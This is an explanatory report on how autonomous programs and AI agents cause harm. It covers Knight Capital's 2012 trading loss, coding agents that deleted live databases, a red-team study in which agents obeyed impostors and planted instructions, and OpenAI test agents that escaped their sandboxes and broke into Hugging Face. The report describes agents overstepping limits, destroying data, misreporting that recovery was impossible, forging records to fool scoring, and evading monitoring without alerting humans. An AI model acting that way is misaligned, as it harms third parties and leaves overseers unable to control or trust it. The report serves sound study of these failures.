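# Accidents and abuse of autonomous programs in connected sectors: how harm happens and who bears the cost

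## What autonomous programs are and how they come to do harm

An autonomous program is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some use artificial intelligence, but many do not. They trade shares, balance power grids, steer vehicles and handle customer complaints. Much of this work takes place in connected sectors, such as health, energy, finance, transport and online retail, whose services depend on shared computer networks. A program can only pay a bill or reroute a truck if it can reach the systems that do those things, and its mistakes can spread through the same connections to people who have never heard of it.

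Autonomous programs cause harm in two ways. A program can misfire, doing damage that neither the organisation that built it nor the one that runs it wanted. Or someone can abuse a program, their own or another's, by deliberately using it to hurt people.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

The simplest autonomous programs follow rules that a person wrote in advance. For example, an automatic trading system compares the market price of an option with the price calculated by its owner's formula, and sends an order to the exchange when the two differ by enough. Nobody reviews the order first, because a person would be too slow. Traders used fixed rules before they had machines to apply them. The American trader Richard Donchian set out rules for buying and selling in 1949, and his staff drew the charts by hand.

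Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, call this design reactive. A reactive program has a list of conditions, each with a response, and no internal picture of its surroundings. It is fast but can handle only situations its designers anticipated. A deliberative program holds some representation of the world and reasons about what to do next, which makes it more flexible but much harder to build. Many designs mix the two.

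An AI agent is an autonomous program in which an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, plans the steps and uses tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. There is no agreed definition beyond that. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently in its definition, while Anthropic emphasizes the model directing its own process and choice of tools. They prefer to assess systems on five dimensions: how they interact with their environment, whether they learn, how autonomous they are, whether they pursue goals, and whether they stay consistent over time. A trading system scores high on autonomy and low on most of the others, but it can still lose a great deal of money.

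### What an agent does, step by step

Suppose someone gives an agent the goal of buying a new water filter for the fridge for under $40, to arrive by Friday. The agent first gathers information by searching the person's email for last year's receipt, finding the model number and opening a few shops' pages. It compares the offers, picks a tool for the next step (the browser, with a saved payment card) and orders from the cheapest seller. It then checks the confirmation page and finds that the filter won't arrive until Monday, so it cancels, orders from the second-cheapest seller and checks again. It stops when a confirmation matches the goal.

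The agent has an advantage over the trading system because nobody had to write a rule about late filters. But it can make an error at every turn of the loop. If the cancellation page fails to load and the agent treats the failure as a success, the person ends up with two filters. The same kind of error does far more harm when the agent is working on a company's database instead of dealing with a shop. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites cases in which agents in use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

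Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorts an agent's tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or moving money. An agent without action tools can mislead its user, but it cannot delete a file or empty an account. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over that period. Stein measured use by downloads, so how often agents ran the tools is unknown. Software and other IT work accounted for about 90% of downloads, so most of the shift happened among programmers, though financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

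Few members of the general public had used agents by early 2026. In March, Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI (2026) polled 2,021 US adults from a panel recruited by home address, which avoids the bias of volunteer polls. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had at some point used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is 4% to 5% of all adults, or slightly more if some who had not used AI that week had tried an agent before.

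The share is probably higher by now. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The data are OpenAI's own, so they are better evidence that use is growing than of how widespread it is. In a July poll by Epoch AI, one in five employed US adults said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, though the question did not separate agents from chatbots. None of these figures includes people affected by someone else's program.

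### What is left to the person

Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for the user's input at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work through many steps from a single instruction if its settings allow. One company can therefore supervise the same software closely while another barely supervises it.

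Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the part that the user still plays. With the water filter, they would look like this:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out single commands | Chooses every step: open this page, press that button |
| 2 | Shares the planning and the work | Does part of the job and can take over at any point |
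| 3 | Leads the work | Answers questions, such as which brand to prefer |
| 4 | Works alone until it meets a risk or gets stuck | Approves the payment |
| 5 | Does everything | Watches |

A level 1 program does not meet the definition of an autonomous program, because a person decides on each action. At level 5, a person who does not watch the program only sets the goal. Among products on the market in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browser agent Operator at level 2 and the programming agent Devin at level 4.

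Scales like this one are much older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. It traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and also points to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use.

Level 4 looks like a sensible compromise, but its value depends largely on whether the approval is meaningful. Feng and colleagues list two unsolved problems with it. The first is how to stop people from losing interest and approving whatever comes up, which makes them closer to observers than approvers. The second is how an agent should recognise a consequential action that nobody told it to flag.

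### Developer, operator, user, third party

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company with a customer service chatbot that OpenAI built for it on top of a language model. OpenAI is the developer. The insurer is the operator ("deployer" in EU law) because it puts the program to work and gives it access, and the insurer's customers are the users. If the insurer also let the chatbot settle claims, a motorist whose car was damaged by a customer would depend on the program too. That motorist would be a third party, who neither built the program nor chose to use it.

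One party can hold several roles. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, and the person who wants a water filter is operator and user at once. Where the roles are separate, the parties see and control very different things:

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and its test results, but often little of the operator's own systems | The model and its built-in limits, for all operators at once |
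| Operator | The program's records and the systems around it, but not why the model produced a given action | What the program can reach, when it must ask, whether it runs at all |
| User | The conversation or the finished result | The request, and sometimes a stop button |
| Third party | The damage, often late | Almost nothing, short of a complaint or a lawsuit |

When a developer corrects a model, every operator benefits, but Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent that runs on it. Users often know less than the table suggests. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what their agents could do, and some misjudged when they had to take over. Third parties know the least because it is generally impossible, as Hoffmann observes, to tell from outside which AI model is inside a system that has hurt someone.

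### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The study draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases in which AI or other algorithms caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from an earlier CSET review of more than 200 cases and tested the list on a new random sample of 200.

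Three of the mechanisms are intentional, and they differ in who means harm. In harm by design, the developer does, usually along with the user. "Nudify" apps, for example, are built to make sexual images of people who never agreed to them. In misuse, only the user intends harm. Trolls have reported TikTok posts by members of minority groups in large numbers, knowing that enough reports could make the platform's software remove a post whether or not it broke a rule. The third mechanism is an attack on the AI system itself. In one experiment, security researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Most of the attacks in the database were also experiments.

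The other three do not require malicious intent. An AI failure is an error, malfunction or bias in the system. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and it miscalculated for more than 19% of them because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Nobody at the agency or the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to check.

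Human oversight fails when the person who should catch a problem does not or cannot. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

Integration harm is the least obvious, because the system works as intended and the damage comes from the setting in which it is used. After Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had dialled 911, and made fewer arrests when they got there.

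AI failures were the most common mechanism by a wide margin, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse because there was too little information about the system. The database relies on press reports, so it over-represents striking cases relative to dull ones such as a bad shift schedule, and some of its systems only advise a person rather than acting alone. Still, many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose software, and Hoffmann concludes that a model's capabilities have so far been a weak guide to how much harm it does.

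### Why intent divides misfire from abuse

The three unintentional mechanisms are forms of misfire and the three intentional ones are forms of abuse. The distinction matters, even though a patient whose records leak is equally exposed either way, because misfires and abuse call for different defences. An operator can look for misfires by running a program under many conditions before trusting it, but an abuser searches for a condition the tests missed and tries again after each repair. Intent also affects who pays. Someone who deliberately does harm is the obvious person to hold responsible, if anyone can find them. After a misfire there is no such person, so the question is whether the developer or operator was careless (negligence) or should pay regardless of care (strict liability).

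Accidents and abuse are sometimes hard to tell apart. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with developers and operators in the middle who never considered the likely effects, or who saw them and went ahead. The study classed these borderline cases as unintentional when there was no evidence either way, so its tally may overstate how much harm was accidental. A misfire can also look like a crime. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. This was a misfire by this definition because OpenAI had not sought the break-in.

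Hijacking is the hardest case to classify. An outsider makes someone else's program serve the outsider's ends, for instance by planting instructions in material that an agent will read. According to Stein, criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hijacking is abuse because someone intends the harm. But to the operator it looks like a misfire, because the operator's own program used the access it was given to do something the operator never wanted. The defences also overlap, since an agent that cannot move money cannot move it by mistake or for a thief. Blame could therefore fall on the outsider or on the operator or developer who left the program vulnerable, and the outsider is often out of reach.

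### From trigger to cost

CSET calls the series of events from an AI system's deployment to the damage a "chain of harm". Hoffmann counts an incident as AI harm only if the system's behaviour connects directly to the injury. Accidents and abuse lead to harm through much the same steps.

In the insurer's chatbot example, the trigger might be a faulty update or a fraudster's message, after which the program starts rejecting valid claims. Its reach is whatever the insurer has connected it to. If that includes the payment system, the program can withhold payments as well as give wrong answers. The fault spreads when repair shops that rely on those payments stop releasing cars. The failure to stop it may have an ordinary cause, such as a supervisor seeing only daily totals that look fine. The harm falls on the motorist, who has no car and loses a week's wages. The insurer, the developer, an insurer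 of either one, or the fraudster might have to cover the cost, but the motorist bears it until one of them does.

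## How a program does damage that nobody intended

In most of the cases below, the program did what its code or instructions led it to do, and the harm came from something its developer or operator had overlooked. Five causes recur, often in combination.

### Five causes

A goal can leave out something that matters. If a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, the agent could meet that goal by closing them unanswered. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 sets of safety tests. In one of them, leading models put a performance target ahead of legal or safety limits, sometimes even though they recognised the violation. An agent can also lose track of a limit during a task. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long job condenses its earlier notes, and the summary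 may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

A program also needs a rule for when to stop. The agent that buys a water filter stops once a confirmation matches the goal. Without that rule, it could order another filter every few minutes, and each order would look correct on its own.

It is harder to spot when a program is acting on wrong information about the state of the system. An empty search result can mean that a database holds nothing or that the search failed, and a program that treats a failed search as an empty database may "repair" a database that was fine.

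When a program has more permissions than its task needs, a small error can do a lot of damage. In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane. The agent had been doing routine work in a test area when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The access key it used was meant for managing web addresses but could also delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours.

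Finally, a program can obey the wrong person. An agent that reads email or group chats receives requests from people who have no right to direct it, and it may carry them out. If the sender means harm, this is hijacking. But a well-meaning colleague can also do damage, for example by asking the agent for a file that its owner wanted to keep private.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs, which contained no AI, made millions of trades that nobody wanted. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

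The program was a router that took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using one of its functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The move left the function without a stopping rule, and nobody noticed because it was not in use.

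In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same on-switch. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. As a result, the switch started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

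Knight had a chance to catch the mistake. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg, which sent smaller orders for each one without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

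Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program from the market, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code was still on those servers, and Power Peg started up there as well.

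By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

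The penalty was $12 million, less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. It had adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash.

The SEC's order lists several points, besides the technician's mistake, at which Knight could have prevented or limited the loss. Knight could have had a second person check the installation, retested Power Peg in 2005, or included the emails in its monitoring. An automatic comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it would have shown the problem almost immediately. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could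 send wrong orders too.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Knight's router could only send orders, but a coding agent can do almost anything a programmer with the same access can do, including deleting a running business's data.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes programs from plain-language requests. He had ordered the agent to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account he repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. A file of standing instructions also prohibited changes without permission. After a query returned no results, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

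The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, which nearly stopped Lemkin from trying. He did get the data back, and The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a way to roll back an app together with its database. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that held real data, and Lemkin put the loss at about 100 hours of work.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what caused the error, because a model produces such answers on request. The setup explains more, since Replit used one database for both testing and live data and gave the agent full access to it. The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the system could enforce it. Replit responded by separating the test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default.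 SaaStr welcomed the change but pointed out that Replit still had no way to enforce a freeze.

In the second case, from early 2026, the program did not disobey an order. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with courses for data engineers. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he describes using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform, but Grigorev did not think two separate setups were worth the cost.

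Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a tool that can build or destroy a whole setup from a written description. Terraform draws up a plan of the changes and then applies it, so a person can read the plan in between. Grigorev let the agent do both steps. Fortune (2026) explained that, because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It deleted the live system, including two and a half years of records and the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

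Grigorev teaches Terraform, so inexperience does not explain the loss. Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes it as the result of a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Both accounts come from the person who was running the agent. They are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but they can't be used to estimate how common such losses are, because people rarely write about agents that cause no damage.

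### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such failures in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six AI agents broad access to real tools and let other people interact with them freely for two weeks in February 2026.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer with 20 gigabytes of storage and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, though Jarvis's was fictional.

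Twenty AI researchers from the lab and its circle took part. They were volunteers, and the organisers encouraged them to break things. Shapira's summary for the study's website counts ten vulnerabilities:

| What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | Goal that left out the owner's needs |
| Three agents followed requests from people other than their owners, and one handed over 124 email records | Wrong person |
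| Jarvis passed on emails containing bank and medical details | Wrong person |
| Two agents kept each other talking, and agents started background tasks with no end | No stopping rule |
| Agents stored one person's messages and files until a mail server failed | No stopping rule |
| Quinn's answers on politically sensitive topics broke off with "unknown error" | Restrictions imposed by the model's supplier |
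| Ash gave in to a researcher's reproaches, deleted parts of its memory and stopped answering other users | Wrong person |
| Ash accepted an impostor as its owner and overwrote its own files | Wrong person |
| Ash followed rules that an outsider had planted in a shared document | Wrong person |
| Ash emailed a made-up accusation to its contacts | Wrong person |

In six of the ten cases, the agent obeyed the wrong person. The number is partly due to the method, since the participants were there to talk the agents into things. But Shapira and colleagues also see a deeper reason. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority.

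In the first episode, Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, gave the agent a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. After Shapira confirmed twice, Ash wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone.

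The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, could see it. The agent had destroyed only its own access, and Wendler had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash asked before taking a drastic step, as a careful agent should, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted instead of Wendler, who would have to deal with the consequences.

The other episode began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways. In the first attempt, Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped sensibly after about three minutes. In the second, it started two background programs that would have run forever and reported that the setup was complete. In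 the third, Flux mistook its own messages for a second copy's and began posting its source code, but sorted out the confusion after six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux each to reply to every message from the other. The first version of the paper reported that the exchange lasted nine days or more. Shapira and colleagues have since corrected this to about one hour, after which the agents ended the exchange themselves. Articles based on the first version may still give the nine-day figure.

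The study also recorded six cases in which the agents behaved well. Ash rejected more than 14 attempts to give it malicious instructions and refused to send an email under a false name. Jarvis, which had already leaked private emails, refused to alter the stored originals. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both it and Mira, and it warned Mira without being told to.

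The study had no control group. Nobody made the same requests to agents with tighter permissions, or to human assistants, who also fall for impostors. One example is enough to show that these failures are possible with these models and this access, but the study can't show how often they happen or how much the permissions contributed. The researchers say they were not trying to estimate failure rates. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so a rate can't be calculated, and several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An operator who follows that advice should expect less trouble, but the study doesn't show how much less.

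### How small error rates add up

Even a very reliable agent will make mistakes if it takes enough steps. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single step goes right is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

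1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how quickly the risk grows.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
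| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the risk of an error below 5% over 1,000 steps, an agent could make only about one error in 19,500 steps. These rates are illustrative, and measured rates are hard to apply to everyday use. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which even the safest agent made tool-related errors in 23.9% of test cases, but this is not a per-step rate, and the models are long out of date.

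In practice, errors are not independent. The formula overstates the risk when an agent notices a mistake and undoes it, as the shopping agent did when it cancelled the late water filter. But one error often causes others, which is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues point out that when an agent wrongly reports success, people and other programs base their next decisions on a false record. Knight's millions of trades likewise all followed from one missing file.

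Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs of 1,000 steps each and makes 1,000 errors in total. If the errors are independent, they will affect about 632 jobs, mostly with one or two errors each. If they come in bursts of 100, they will affect only about ten jobs, but each will have about 100 errors and go badly wrong. An operator who counts only the number of jobs with errors would think the agent far safer in the second case.

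The error rate can also change during a job. Li and colleagues cite research in which the rate at which models refused harmful requests shifted by 30% to 70% when they were working with very long text. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to how often a program will make errors a thousand steps into a job.

Dependence also weakens double-checking. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but they may still miss one in ten if they share a blind spot. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents Doug and Mira received an email from someone posing as their owner, who warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They rightly refused to believe it and confirmed each other's judgement. But both relied on a reply from that Discord account, so they would have trusted the impostor if the warning had been true.

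### Why reversibility matters more than frequency

The number of errors an agent makes is a poor measure of the damage it does. An agent that misfiles one document in a hundred makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, which take about eight hours to correct at five minutes each. An agent that makes only one error in 10,000 tasks does more damage if that error deletes a company's only copy of its customer records.

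Whether an error can be undone often depends on choices that have little to do with the AI model. The agents at Replit and PocketOS did much the same thing. Lemkin had a working backup and lost some time, whereas PocketOS's hosting company kept the backups where the same command could delete them. An operator usually can't make a model more accurate, but it can store backups out of the agent's reach, put a waiting period on deletions, or withhold permission to delete altogether.

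Some actions cannot be undone. A leaked email's bank details can't be erased from a stranger's memory, and Knight could not simply hand back shares it had bought from other investors. The remaining protection is a check before the agent acts, either by a person or by a fixed limit like the one Knight never connected to its router. A person doing the check must have the authority to refuse the action, and it is easy to choose someone who doesn't, as with Ash's "nuclear option".

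## AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests

In most of the accidents so far, the operator was harmed first. Knight lost its own money, and Lemkin and Grigorev lost their own data. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover the break-in.

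The two detailed accounts of the incident are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

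OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent must break into a practice target, using only the flaw that the task names, and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran its models without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure the most they could do.

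The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. They had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they could all install software packages from a shared internal server.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution because the target cannot be broken into through the named flaw, which is hard to establish in advance. In OpenAI's runs, no model solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

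OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did, and agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report puts the first stray file on the package server at 20 April. The main events after that were:

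| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–12 May | Two agents in training get tasks that depend on files they cannot reach. One tries to reach the internet and fails. The other leaves a note on the package server asking for the missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging notes and some forbidden internet access. |
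| 26 June | Agents running ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down. Responders discover the takeover and take the server offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server. |
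| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Agents in later test runs take control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert goes off, and about five and a half hours later OpenAI starts to stop the runs. |
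| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion came on 27 June, two weeks before it began. The responders worked out that agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other systems, but the run continued.

A week later the server failed, and this time the responders cut the agents off. But OpenAI admits that the leaders handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company blocked the routes the agents had used and let the tests resume two days after discovering the takeover. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and they then exploited another previously unknown flaw in the server.

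### Inside Hugging Face

The new message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had judged its task impossible asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

No person coordinated the agents. One agent with a large computing budget began to hand out work, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others adopted rules for pausing or vetoing plans. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of the same ability could not have.

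On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own programs on Hugging Face's live systems. They reached 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

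Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or apps. But Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

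Safety filters also slowed the victim's investigation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for the agents that carried out the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

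### What the agents were after

On 21 July OpenAI said the agents had wanted the solutions to ExploitGym, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. By their account, within hours of starting the message board the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer to any task. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their later work was aimed at fooling that check.

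OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Scoring depended only on the flag, so the agents could have got full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents by main motive and assigned about 60 to the scoring program and about 30 to solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, and the two motives overlap. It is fairly certain that both motives were present, but less certain which one mattered more.

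Agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the transcripts contain forged entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could see. The forgeries were meant to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

### What the agents knew

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can look for signs that an agent recognised a limit. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

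Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began took part in it. One refused to take part. Another kept using its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person.

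No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

These agents detected a limit and crossed it, unlike Knight's router, which could not detect that its orders were wrong. Some models did the same in the safety tests that Li and colleagues reviewed, but this time the systems belonged to a real company.

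The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, review most of it. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Its reviews could therefore make the agents look more innocent or better organised than they were. The findings about motive depend much more on the model's judgement than the quotations and message counts do.

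### Misalignment or ordinary neglect

OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of both alignment and security. AISI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. OpenAI blames the alignment failure on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their goal. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and 93% of the tasks discussed there had never been solved by any model. OpenAI also concludes that its security controls depended too much on one another, so agents that got past one could get past the rest.

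OpenAI also tested what its usual precautions would have done. When it gave models the standard instructions from its programming product, they tried to compromise systems outside the test less than 1% as often as they did without those instructions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The system that OpenAI now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests with hindsight, so the results may overstate how well the precautions work.

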